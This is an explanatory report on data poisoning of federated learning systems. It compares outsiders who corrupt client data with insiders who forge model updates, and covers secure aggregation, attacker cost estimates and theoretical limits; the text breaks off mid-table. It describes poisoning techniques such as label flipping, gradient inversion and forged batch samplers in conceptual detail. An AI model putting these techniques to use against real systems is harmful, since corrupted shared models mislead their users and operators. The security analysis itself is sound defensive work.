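# Data poisoning of federated learning by outsiders

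## How a user's data reach the shared model in federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones and tablets in mind. Google trains language models for its phone keyboard this way, and hospitals and banks have adopted the method for records they cannot pool.

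Federated learning keeps training data on users' devices mainly to protect privacy, but this makes it somewhat less secure, because whoever runs the server cannot check the data for errors. Data poisoning exploits this weakness. An attacker corrupts the training data of some clients, and their devices, working as designed, turn the corrupted data into harmful changes to the shared model.

One of the first uses that McMahan and colleagues proposed for federated learning was a model on the phone that predicts which photographs a user will view again or share. The user's behaviour (deleting, sharing, viewing) supplies the labels, so nobody has to add them by hand. A simpler example is a photo app that learns to name the animal in a picture from the tags that users give their photographs. Most users tag dogs correctly, but on some phones a few hundred photographs of dogs are tagged "cat", perhaps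 because the user imported an album that an attacker had deliberately mistagged. The attacker has not tampered with the app on those phones or the messages it sends.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which determine the answer it gives for each picture. Training means adjusting the parameters until the answers fit the labelled examples better. In federated learning this happens in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

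1. The server selects *n* of the *N* clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program goes through the photographs in small batches and after each batch shifts the parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces the error on that batch.
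4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them. An update is the client's new parameters minus the ones it downloaded.
5. The server adds the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins with a fresh selection.

The formula for step 4 is the aggregation rule. The plain rule is an average in which a client with more data usually counts for more. In a lightly adapted version of the notation that Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, use, it reads

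$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\sum_{i \in S} m_i \, \Delta_i}{\sum_{i \in S} m_i}, \qquad \Delta_i = w_i - w$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters at the start of the round, $S$ for the set of selected clients, $w_i$ for the parameters client $i$ ends up with, $\Delta_i$ for its update and $m_i$ for the number of examples it trained on.

Suppose the animal model had only two parameters, currently (1.00, 2.00), and the server picked three phones, all with correct tags.

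| Phone | Photographs | Update | Photographs × update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (+0.20, −0.10) | (+20, −10) |
| B | 300 | (+0.10, 0.00) | (+30, 0) |
| C | 600 | (+0.05, −0.05) | (+30, −30) |
| Sum | 1,000 | | (+80, −40) |

Dividing the sum by 1,000 gives an average update of (+0.08, −0.04), and the new model is (1.08, 1.96).

Now let phone B be one of those with dogs tagged as cats. Its app trains just as faithfully as before, but on wrong answers, and say that its update comes out as (−0.10, 0.00). The sum in the last column falls to (+20, −40) and the model moves to (1.02, 1.96). A phone with 30 per cent of the photographs has undone three quarters of the progress on the first parameter and left the second alone. The weighting matters too. If B held 1,200 mislabelled photographs instead of 300 and sent the same update, the first parameter would move by about −0.04, which is the wrong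 direction altogether. (The numbers are invented. Real models have far more parameters, and how large an update bad labels can produce is an empirical matter.)

McMahan and colleagues point out that federated learning matches ordinary, centralised training exactly if every client takes a single step, computed on all its data at once. The weighted average of these steps then equals the step that a central trainer would take on the pooled data, so B's mislabelled dogs do the same harm as they would in a conventional dataset. In practice, phones have slow and intermittent connections but compute quickly by comparison, so each client takes many steps before it reports. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, each client also moves further towards a model that suits its own data before the server averages, which makes the equivalence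 with pooled training approximate.

It is a little surprising that averaging works after clients have trained separately for many steps. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original model. This is why every client downloads the same model at the start of each round. A client with poisoned data starts from that model too, so its changes combine with everyone else's.

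### What the server can and cannot check

A developer who trains a model centrally has the pictures. They can look through a sample, pay people to relabel some of them, remove duplicates, or throw out everything from a supplier whose labels turn out to be poor. All of these checks require the examples themselves. In federated learning, the server "never sees raw data", as Avent and colleagues put it, and the labels stay on the phone with the pictures. The server receives B's update of (−0.10, 0.00) but cannot see the photos that produced it.

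The server also cannot confirm how much data a client has. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which each client reports its number of examples together with its update already multiplied by that number, as in the last column of the table. The figure of 300 for phone B therefore comes from phone B itself. Honest software will report the number of photographs correctly, but a correct count is no evidence that the photographs are good.

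The operator can still test the model on a standard dataset in the data centre, or send it to clients that took no part in training and measure its errors there. Avent and colleagues describe both as normal practice before a release. Such tests may show that the model has become worse, but they don't identify the phone responsible, and they can only find errors on the kinds of input they contain. A test set from elsewhere may be a poor guide because, as McMahan and colleagues remark, the photographs people take on their phones probably differ a good deal from those they post on public sites like Flickr. If the test includes few dogs of the sort that B's owner mislabelled, it won't detect the damage.

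Only the update remains, and a single update is hard to interpret. The minus sign on B's first parameter might come from wrong tags or just as easily from correct tags on unusual dogs.

### Phones and institutions

Federated systems come in two main kinds, which differ in how much one bad client can affect the shared model. Cross-device systems train on phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices. The server typically selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. It generally keeps no lasting identifier for a device, and a device may never take part again, so the server cannot build a record of which devices have sent odd updates.

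Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented current example. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese language model that Google trained in the way described so far. Training ran for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. Some 35.5 million devices were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed, each to a little over two rounds on average. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. An attacker who had corrupted the data on a given phone would have had roughly a one in four chance of that phone contributing to the model. The chance was higher for phones that were available often, or when few others were.

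Google has since changed the design. In the system that Daly and colleagues now use for Gboard, the phone encrypts its training data and uploads them once instead of computing an update. Training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the data. In a comparable run, 17.8 million devices uploaded data in about six days, and all of those uploads went into the model. Poisoning remains possible because the data still come from phones that Google does not control, and engineers still cannot look at them. A listed program could in principle screen the examples inside the sealed area before training on them, which no server could do under the older design, but Daly and colleagues use the system for privacy, along with faster and more accurate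 training. Nearly all research on poisoning assumes the older design, in which clients send updates.

Cross-silo systems connect institutions and typically have 2 to 100 clients, according to Avent and colleagues. The clients run in data centres, are almost always available and can all take part in every round, and the server can identify each one. The Cancer AI Alliance, a network of four American cancer centres, is a current example. Fred Hutch (2026), its Seattle member, reports that the alliance is testing its platform on eight pilot projects, one of which aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Each centre receives the model, trains it on about 70 per cent of its own de-identified records, and returns the parameters for merging. Each centre then tests the merged model on its other 30 per cent. Dana-Farber reports that the four centres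 together hold the records of over a million patients.

A phone in a Gboard round is one of 6,500 clients whose updates are averaged, whereas a cancer centre is one of four. The centre also supplies part of the test data, so labels that are wrong throughout its records would distort both the training and the evaluation. However, an institution has staff who can examine its records and partners who know whom to contact, while most phone owners will never go through their tags.

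### Heterogeneity, robust aggregation and secure aggregation

Heterogeneity means that honest clients' data differ. Wang and colleagues define it as clients holding different amounts of data, which may also come from different distributions. For example, one user photographs greyhounds at the race track, while another photographs the cats in her street. Although both users tag their photos correctly, their updates point in different directions.

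Institutions' data are not uniform either. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports, among other things, on a federated system that three American nuclear-security laboratories now run on their own proprietary data. It warns that sites which share a data format may still mean different things by it. If two hospitals filled in the same field by different conventions, it would look from the server rather as if one of them had mislabelled its patients.

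Robust aggregation rules drop, trim or shrink unusual updates instead of averaging everything that arrives. They are meant to limit the influence of harmful updates without anyone looking at the data, on the assumption that these updates are a minority and will stand out from the honest majority. Heterogeneity makes this difficult, because the greyhound owner's update also stands out, and a rule strict enough to exclude phone B's update may exclude hers too.

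Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about any single one. It is used because updates can leak the data behind them. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word in its vocabulary. A client's update changes only the parameters for words its user has recently typed, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words those were. *DisAgg* (2026) likewise argues for hiding updates even from a server that follows the rules, since it could still inspect what it receives.

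In the basic version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. For the first parameter in the poisoned round above, the weighted updates from phones A, B and C are +20, −30 and +30. If A and B agree on 57, B and C on 12, and A and C on 40, with the first-named phone adding each time, the server receives 117, −75 and −22. These values are individually meaningless to the server, but they add up to 20, the correct total. The full protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues does this for every parameter, uses arithmetic that makes each masked value look random, and still works if up to a third of the phones drop out halfway. Google used secure aggregation and a successor to it in the older Gboard system.

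Masking of this kind also hides bad updates. *CQSA* (2026) notes that it limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. In the example, the −30 from phone B was the only trace of the mislabelled dogs to leave the phone, and the server sees only the total of 20. A robust rule that compares individual updates would have nothing to compare unless the clients and the server also carried out the comparison under encryption.

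## Outsiders and insiders: what each attacker controls

The harmful update from phone B in the animal-photo example could be the work of an outsider or an insider. An outsider, as defined here, can change the training data of some clients but cannot tamper with their software or the updates they send. An insider controls the client completely and can send any update.

Suppose the attacker wants to wipe the two-parameter model, moving it from (1.00, 2.00) to (0, 0), while phones A and C send their usual honest updates. An insider on phone B can simply write down an update of (−3.5, −6.5) and report 300 photographs, and the new model lands almost exactly on zero. An outsider would have to find 300 photographs and tags from which the unmodified app computes that same update, and there may be no such set. In symbols,

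$$\text{outsider: } \Delta_i = \mathrm{Train}(w, D_i') - w \qquad\qquad \text{insider: } \Delta_i = \text{any vector}$$

where $D_i'$ is the corrupted dataset, which the outsider chooses, and Train is the honest program, which the outsider has to take as it comes.

The same goes for the number of examples, which determines how much an update counts in the average. An insider can report any number, but an outsider can raise it only by adding examples that the phone then has to process. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker to 100 times as much data as the average client holds, because a phone can process only so much in one round and an institution could spot and remove an outsized contribution.

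Many surveys use "outsider" differently from this report. In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) count the server and all participants as insiders, and outsiders are people who eavesdrop on the connection or use the finished model. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) makes the same division. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) and *Federated Learning* (2024), outsiders are mainly people who sniff traffic. Lyu and colleagues would count a user who mistags his own photographs as an insider, but this report counts him as an outsider because he doesn't tamper with the app. Someone who slips a mistagged album onto other people's phones fits their scheme poorly, being neither a participant nor an eavesdropper.

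### Seeing the model and adapting to it

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to determine which attackers a working federated system should expect. They considered only indiscriminate attacks and sorted attackers by whether they poison data or updates, whether they can see the shared model, and whether they act once before training or again in every round. They consider two of the eight resulting combinations practical.

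Two of the eight combinations are impossible because the attacker would have to rewrite a client's updates without being able to read the model that the client has just downloaded. In three more, the attacker can see the whole model but mounts a weaker attack than they could, either by poisoning only data or by poisoning only once. Shejwalkar and colleagues call these unreasonable because an attacker who can see the model must have broken into the phone, and could then do more damage by poisoning updates in every round. They also exclude an attacker who poisons data afresh each round without seeing the model, since this attacker has nothing to adapt to, and so are left with one outsider and one insider.

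| | Data poisoning without sight of the model | Model poisoning with full sight of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Outsider | Insider |
| Controls | Training data of some clients | Whole clients, including their updates |
| Knows of the model | No parameters or outputs, perhaps the general design | All parameters, whenever the server picks one of the attacker's clients |
| Adapts the attack | No, fixed before training | Yes, in every round |
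| Reaches | Up to 0.1% of clients | Up to 0.01% of clients |

An outsider is defined only by controlling data rather than updates. The other rows describe what usually comes with this.

Whether an outsider can see the model depends on the setting. A phone's owner learns nothing about the model in training by using the app, because a different copy makes the suggestions. An institution may be more open. In the Cancer AI Alliance, an employee of one of the centres might be able to read the model and edit patient records but not alter the training program. By the definition, this employee is still an outsider. Avent and colleagues (Peter Kairouz is an author of both papers) were also more willing to assume that attackers can see the model, since the server sends it to clients for training, though they acknowledge that an attacker may have only a copy from an earlier round.

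An insider sees the current model more often when rounds are larger. If the attacker controls a share $p$ of all clients and the server picks $n$ clients at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the attacker's is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.01 per cent, the low share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, this chance is about 0.5 per cent with 50 phones per round and about 48 per cent with 6,500, as in the Japanese Gboard run.

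Even an insider would not normally see the updates that honest clients send. Some published attacks require seeing them, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, regard these attacks as impractical. The attacker would have to wait for the slowest client before computing a harmful update, and might then miss the upload deadline.

An outsider can change the data while training is under way. A user can retag photographs every week, for example. Shejwalkar and colleagues are probably right that, without the model, it is hard to know which changes would help. But an outsider can still learn a little from the finished product, such as by checking whether the next release of the app has started to label dogs as cats.

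### How many clients an attacker can reach

Earlier research on indiscriminate attacks assumed that the attacker had compromised 20 to 50 per cent of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. For Gboard, which they say has about a billion installations, these limits would still mean a million phones with bad data or 100,000 under full control. A share of 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones.

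Shejwalkar and colleagues' main argument is cost. An attacker who wants full control of phones can buy them for about $25 each and unlock their operating systems. At that price, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million and 250 million cost over $6 billion, not counting the wages of the people who run them. The alternatives are to rent a large, undetected network of hijacked devices or to build one by compromising a popular app. Either way, the attacker must evade anti-malware scanners and Android's own checks for tampering, and may need a team of engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with a frequently changing app. Anyone with that kind of access to millions of phones could make money more directly by stealing bank logins or demanding ransoms. The most plausible way to control a double-digit share of the phones is to work for the company that makes the app, and Shejwalkar and colleagues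 remark that such a person could probably take over the server as well.

This is a strong argument about insiders, but most of it does not apply to outsiders, who do not need to buy, unlock or hide anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not estimate the cost of spreading a mistagged album or paying users to mislabel their pictures. Their figure of 0.1 per cent was not measured, but based on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists at a Google workshop in 2020. Avent and colleagues, whose survey they draw on, wrote that data poisoning might reach many more clients than model poisoning, especially among phones, but called for more research. It seems best to treat the 0.1 per cent as an informed guess that one popular source of bad data could prove wrong.

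Chen and colleagues also reject the assumption that an attacker controls 20 to 50 per cent of clients, partly because of cost and partly because the server picks clients at random. Many published attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least 4 picked. If an attack needs the same client in five consecutive rounds, the chance that the server picks that client each time is 1 in 100,000. These figures count against attacks that depend on how many malicious clients are picked, or when. They matter less for an outsider whose bad photographs stay on the phone and can affect training whenever the server picks it.

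An insider, by contrast, can sometimes succeed with very few clients. If the server takes a plain average, an insider can destroy the model in a single round by multiplying one update by an enormous number, such as the 10 to the power of 20 that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 come with no robust aggregation rule.

The percentages make little sense for institutions, since one of them may be a quarter of all clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore count the people whose data the institutions hold, and assume that the attacker controls the data contributed by a small share of these customers or patients. They dismiss model poisoning in such networks because the attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay undetected throughout training, or persuade a member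 to break its contract with the others. This is reasonable for strangers, but an employee who edits records is harder to dismiss, since one person could corrupt much of what an institution contributes.

### Fake and compromised clients

All of these estimates assume that clients are real users' devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake accounts because, they argue, a company that cannot keep out millions of them should fix that before adopting federated learning. They cite a CNN report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.

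Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found that research on poisoning had split over what the attacker controls. Some researchers study attackers who take over less than 1 per cent of the genuine clients, an assumption that suits well-guarded apps like Gboard and Siri. Others study attackers who add enough fake clients to make up more than 10 per cent of the total. A fake client may be a spam account or an emulated phone, and one computer can run many emulated phones. Fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones, but they hold no real user's data, so the attacker knows less about what honest updates look like.

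To compare costs, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that control of a hijacked device sells for $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the app under attack. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must therefore buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100. They also propose a hybrid attack. The attacker takes over a handful of real clients, trains an image generator on their pictures, and gives the synthetic pictures to many fake clients, which use them to compute harmful updates.

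They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, split among 1,000 clients. In the runs below, about 20 per cent of the clients were malicious, and the server used the median of the updates instead of the average.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy of the shared model | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised | 10.61% | $20,000 |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | 13.29% | $250 |
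| 251 fake | 32.78% | $251 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so the hybrid attack, which used data from a single real client, ruined the model almost as thoroughly as the expensive one. The prices are assumptions, but they differ so much that even large errors would not change their order.

All the attackers in this experiment are insiders, because they write their updates directly. Clients are fake or compromised depending on how the attacker obtained them, and both outsiders and insiders can use either kind. For example, an attacker who runs a doctored app on an emulated phone is an insider, while one who uses a fake account to run the genuine app on invented photographs is an outsider. A few thousand such accounts might give an outsider control of far more than 0.1 per cent of a small service's clients at little cost. Mozaffari and colleagues left out data poisoning because they consider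 it strictly weaker, so their results don't measure how much harm these accounts would do.

### Borderline cases

Someone who pays users to tag dogs as cats is an outsider if the users keep the ordinary app, but an insider if they also install a modified version. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware might one day certify that an update was computed correctly from pictures taken with the phone's own camera. This would expose the modified app, and probably the imported album too, but not a wrong tag the owner typed by hand.

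An outsider can also contaminate the data that other people's devices record. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) tests this on DÏoT, a system that monitors home networks for hijacked gadgets such as cameras and smart plugs. Each client is a home's security gateway, which is also its wi-fi router. It learns what normal traffic from each type of gadget looks like and flags anything else. The attacker hijacks some gadgets, or connects their own, and makes them send small amounts of malware traffic. The gateway records and trains on this along with the ordinary traffic, and the shared model gradually comes to treat the malware traffic as normal.

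This attacker has hacked into people's homes but is still an outsider, because the gadgets only supply data and the gateways run their proper software throughout. Nguyen and colleagues even assume that the attacker knows all the parameters of the detection system, which is one of the combinations that Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out for phones. This knowledge helps the attacker judge how much malware traffic to add, because if there is too much, the current model recognises it and keeps it out of the training data. In tests on five types of gadget, malware traffic could on average reach about 37 per cent of the volume of ordinary traffic before this happened.

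In an experiment with 100 simulated gateways, the attack succeeded completely when 20 of them had hijacked gadgets behind them and the malware traffic came to 35 per cent of the ordinary traffic. It fell short when the attacker reached 5 gateways or fewer. Twenty per cent is 200 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning, although they were considering indiscriminate attacks and this one is a backdoor. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the route exists than that it is easy to use. In *DÏoT* (2018), the system's designers assumed that gadgets would be clean at first and that gateways would stay secure, but they warned of poisoning when the system was retrained later.

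Corrupted data often has no attacker behind it. Avent and colleagues mention users who mark a recommendation as irrelevant by accident, cameras with poor resolution, and bugs that invert the pixels of an image or run words together before training. They think such failures generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. The server might receive much the same update from a failure as from an outsider's attack. Random slips tend to cancel out in the average, whereas an attacker can make every corrupted phone err in the same direction. Errors from a bug are less likely to cancel out than random slips, because a bug can affect every phone with the same version of the app, a larger share than any attacker could hope to corrupt.

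*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack that leaves every picture and label unchanged. A client normally draws its training batches at random, and the attack replaces the code that draws them. In the simpler version, the new code rates the client's examples with a separate small model and selects the ones that are hardest for that model. A more elaborate version learns by trial and error which level of difficulty does the most harm. The client still fits its own examples reasonably well, but the shared model gets worse at classifying new pictures.

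Liu and colleagues call this data poisoning and point out that the attacker needs only read access to the data. But the attacker also has to build the forged sampler into the client's software, during development or maintenance, which makes them an insider. With at most 10 of 100 clients compromised, BadSampler cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from 59.1 to 39.8 per cent. Label flipping, which an outsider could do, lowered the same model's accuracy by 1.9 points. This was a mild form of label flipping, since the attacker relabelled only one class, but counting BadSampler as data poisoning would still greatly exaggerate what outsiders can do. An outsider able to delete photographs could crudely imitate BadSampler by removing the easy ones, but could not update the selection as training went on.

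### Attacks on systems in use

A brief web search in December 2026 found no named case of anyone poisoning a deployed federated system. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise "documented incidents" as well as academic research and industry reports, from fields including healthcare and finance, but they identify no specific incident in the abstract. The attack on DÏoT used recorded traffic and affected no real homes.

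The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and it is weaker still for attacks by outsiders. An operator who cannot inspect the data may never suspect an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model is right about 80 per cent of the time may have no way of knowing that it could have reached 85 per cent.

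## How far an attacker can go by changing data alone

Suppose ten clients train a model that is a single number, the average of all their data. Each client sends the average of its own data, and the server averages the ten figures. Valid data lie between 0 and 1, and the data of the nine honest clients average 0.5. An outsider who can change only the tenth client's data can raise the result to at most (9 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.55, by replacing every value with 1. An insider who controls that client can ignore the data and send 5.5, which raises the result to 1.0. If they send 95.5, the result is 10, which is impossible for an average of valid data.

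Uncompromised client software limits what an outsider can do by changing data, because it only reports an average over the client's data. In models with millions of parameters, most conceivable updates also cannot result from training on any dataset. How much these limits protect the model depends on which data the client software accepts and how the server combines the updates.

### Updates that no data can produce

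Theoretical work on this question usually describes updates in terms of gradients. The gradient of the error has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the error rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. If each client takes one step per round, sending an update amounts to sending a gradient.

Take a simple version of the animal-photo model that computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of pixel values and then turns the scores into probabilities. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, work out the gradient for models of this kind. For a single picture, the entry for class $j$ and pixel $k$ is

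$$g_{jk} = (p_j - t_j)\, x_k$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$, $t_j$ is 1 if the picture has label $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_k$ is the value of the pixel. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so do all three quantities, and no entry can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, however absurd the picture or its label. An insider can send an entry of 1,000.

The formula also rules out some directions. Both the probabilities and the $t_j$ add up to 1 over all classes, so the entries for any one pixel add up to zero. No dataset can raise the weight of a pixel for dogs, cats and every other class at once. This restriction doesn't hinder an outsider, because raising all the scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some updates that are impossible to produce from data would therefore be useless to an attacker anyway, and in this model the limit on size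 matters much more than the limit on direction.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, but comparing how many numbers an outsider can choose with how many parameters the model has gives a rough idea of the limits. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network. Single pictures can therefore produce only a small fraction of all possible gradients. If a client has 300 pictures, an outsider can choose 921,600 numbers, which is still fewer than the millions of parameters in many image models. Label flipping leaves much less choice. With ten classes, each picture has nine wrong labels, and in the simple model above, relabeling a dog as a cat changes the gradient by an amount that depends only on the picture.

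Even if changing data can produce only a small share of all possible updates, some of those may be very harmful. To test this, Bouaziz and colleagues gave data poisoners the advantages that insiders usually have. Their attacker sees the parameters, has a separate set of similar pictures, and makes new poisoned pictures at every training step. The attacker first computes the update that an insider would like to send, then searches for pictures whose gradients come as close to it as possible. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy attacks, which use it to reconstruct a user's pictures from an update. In a privacy attack, matching pictures certainly exist because real pictures produced the update, but a malicious update may have no exact match, so the attacker has to use the closest one available.

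These attacks did less harm overall than sending the malicious updates directly. But some reduced neural networks to guessing, including some that used only valid pixel values. In the case most favourable to the attacker, poisoning 1 per cent of the examples was enough.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi restricted the attacker further, to changing only labels. At each step, the attacker calculates how far a new label on each picture they control would turn the overall gradient against the honest one, then flips the labels with the largest effect, up to a fixed limit. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of flips within that limit would turn that step's gradient further, provided the model is of the simple kind above and the server takes a plain average. Changing 5 per cent of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. Against two robust aggregation rules, the attack was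 nearly as effective as "Little is Enough", a well-known insider attack that shifts the average honest update by an amount small enough to evade such rules.

Both experiments suggest that being limited to changing data handicaps an attacker less than one might expect. But the attackers in these experiments read the model and rewrite the data at every step, which an outsider who has slipped a mistagged album onto a phone cannot do. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier poisoning of neural networks, with data fixed in advance, had only slightly reduced accuracy. Much of an ordinary outsider's weakness probably comes from being unable to see the model and adjust the data in response.

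### When a dataset can match an insider

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions data poisoning can achieve everything that an insider can. ("Byzantine" is the usual word in this literature for clients that may send anything, and comes from a classic puzzle about treacherous generals.) They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and all users share a common one, $\rho$. Training looks for the models that minimise

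$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its user's data $D_n$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises distance between the personal models and the shared one. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal models move closer to the shared model, and the method approaches ordinary federated learning.

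The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The errors are convex, which means roughly that they form a single bowl with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- A user who supplies enough examples consistent with some model will get that model back as their personal one, as closely as desired, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression, with each user's errors added up rather than averaged, so that more data count for more.
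- The server takes steps of constant size, and the insider's updates settle down to a fixed value instead of changing for ever.

Under certain conditions, if an insider can steer the shared model to some target, some dataset can also bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

The ten-client example shows how the proof works. Suppose each of the nine honest users has enough data to fix their personal model at 0.5, and an insider has brought the shared model to 1.0. The penalty pulls the shared model back towards each honest user's model with a force of 2λ × (1.0 − 0.5) = λ, for a total of 9λ. The shared model can stay at 1.0 only if the insider's updates have settled at an equal pull in the opposite direction.

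The next step replaces the insider with a client whose personal model stays fixed and exerts the same pull. That model's value θ must satisfy 2λ × (θ − 1.0) = 9λ, so θ = 5.5, the same number the insider sent at the start of this section. Because the errors are convex, the shared model settles where the pulls balance, regardless of the path it took. Finally, the attacker needs a dataset from which honest training learns a personal model of 5.5. They label ordinary inputs with the answers such a model would give, and add examples until the personal model is close enough to 5.5.

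This last step fails in the ten-client example because data consistent with an average of 5.5 must include values far above 1, which the client rejects. The theorem avoids the problem because it puts no upper limit on the answers in linear regression. The obstacle is less serious in classification, where labels come from a fixed list. Even a model with enormous parameters can assign those labels to ordinary pictures, so an attacker can describe an extreme model with valid examples, though they may need a great many.

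Farhadkhani and colleagues calculate that in linear regression a single poisoned example is enough to reach any target, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users $N$, and its answer in proportion to $N^2$. They acknowledge that a basic check for outliers could catch such an example. The attacker can instead spread the effect over about $N^2$ examples with inputs of ordinary size, so ten times as many users require a hundred times as many examples. By the same arithmetic, the answers in these examples would still grow with $N$, and a check on the answers might expose them.

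They also tested an attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted a shared model that classifies every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with every 9 as a 0. The attacker generated random images near the boundaries between classes, where a label gives the most information about the model, and labelled them as the desired personal model would. Only 2,000 such images, against 60,000 honest ones, produced the shared model the attacker wanted.

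This result is striking, but an outsider would find it hard to repeat. Many of the images had pixel values outside the valid range, so the simplest check would reject them. A version with valid pixels needed around 100,000 images, and was tested with one attacker against two honest users. That is about 17 times as many images as an honest user had in the main experiment, which is within the limit of 100 times that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. But the attacker made up a third of all users, far above their limit of 0.1 per cent. Farhadkhani and colleagues also started training close to the poisoned model because convergence was slow. The experiment therefore shows that the model stays there once it arrives, but is weaker evidence that it would get there in a realistic number of rounds. They also derived the images from an insider attack in which the attacker had already observed the shared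 model during training. An outsider would have to guess how strongly the honest users' updates will counteract the attack.

The squared penalty also helps the attacker, since a client's pull grows without limit as its personal model moves away from the shared one. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used the plain distance instead, no client could pull harder than $\lambda$, and even the insider attack failed on MNIST. For neural networks, they apply the theory only to the last layer, with the other layers fixed in advance. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by feeding made-up intermediate values straight into the last layer. They concede that this is not quite data poisoning, because an attacker would still have to find images that produce those values.

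Data poisoning can therefore match an insider's attack in some cases, but the proof doesn't show that an outsider could do this against a working system, where the amount of data and its permitted range are both limited.

### Errors that no aggregation rule can avoid

An outsider can do some damage without extreme data or any knowledge of the model. Suppose nine of ten clients report 0 and one reports 1, and the server's operator knows that one client is poisoned but not which. If the client reporting 1 is poisoned, the honest average is 0. If that client is honest and its user has unusual data, one of the zeros is false and the honest average is 1/9. No aggregation rule can tell these cases apart, because the server receives the same ten valid numbers in both. The best compromise is 1/18, which is wrong in either case.

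Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use this kind of argument to prove a general lower limit. When data poisoning affects $f$ of $n$ clients, the worst-case error of any method in which clients send information based on gradients is at least of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

"Error" here means how much worse the final model fits the honest clients' data than the best possible model would. "Of the order of" means up to a factor that does not depend on the quantities in the formula.

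| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | Number of poisoned clients, which must be fewer than half |
| $n$ | Number of all clients |
| $\zeta^2$ (zeta squared) | Limit on heterogeneity: the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient |
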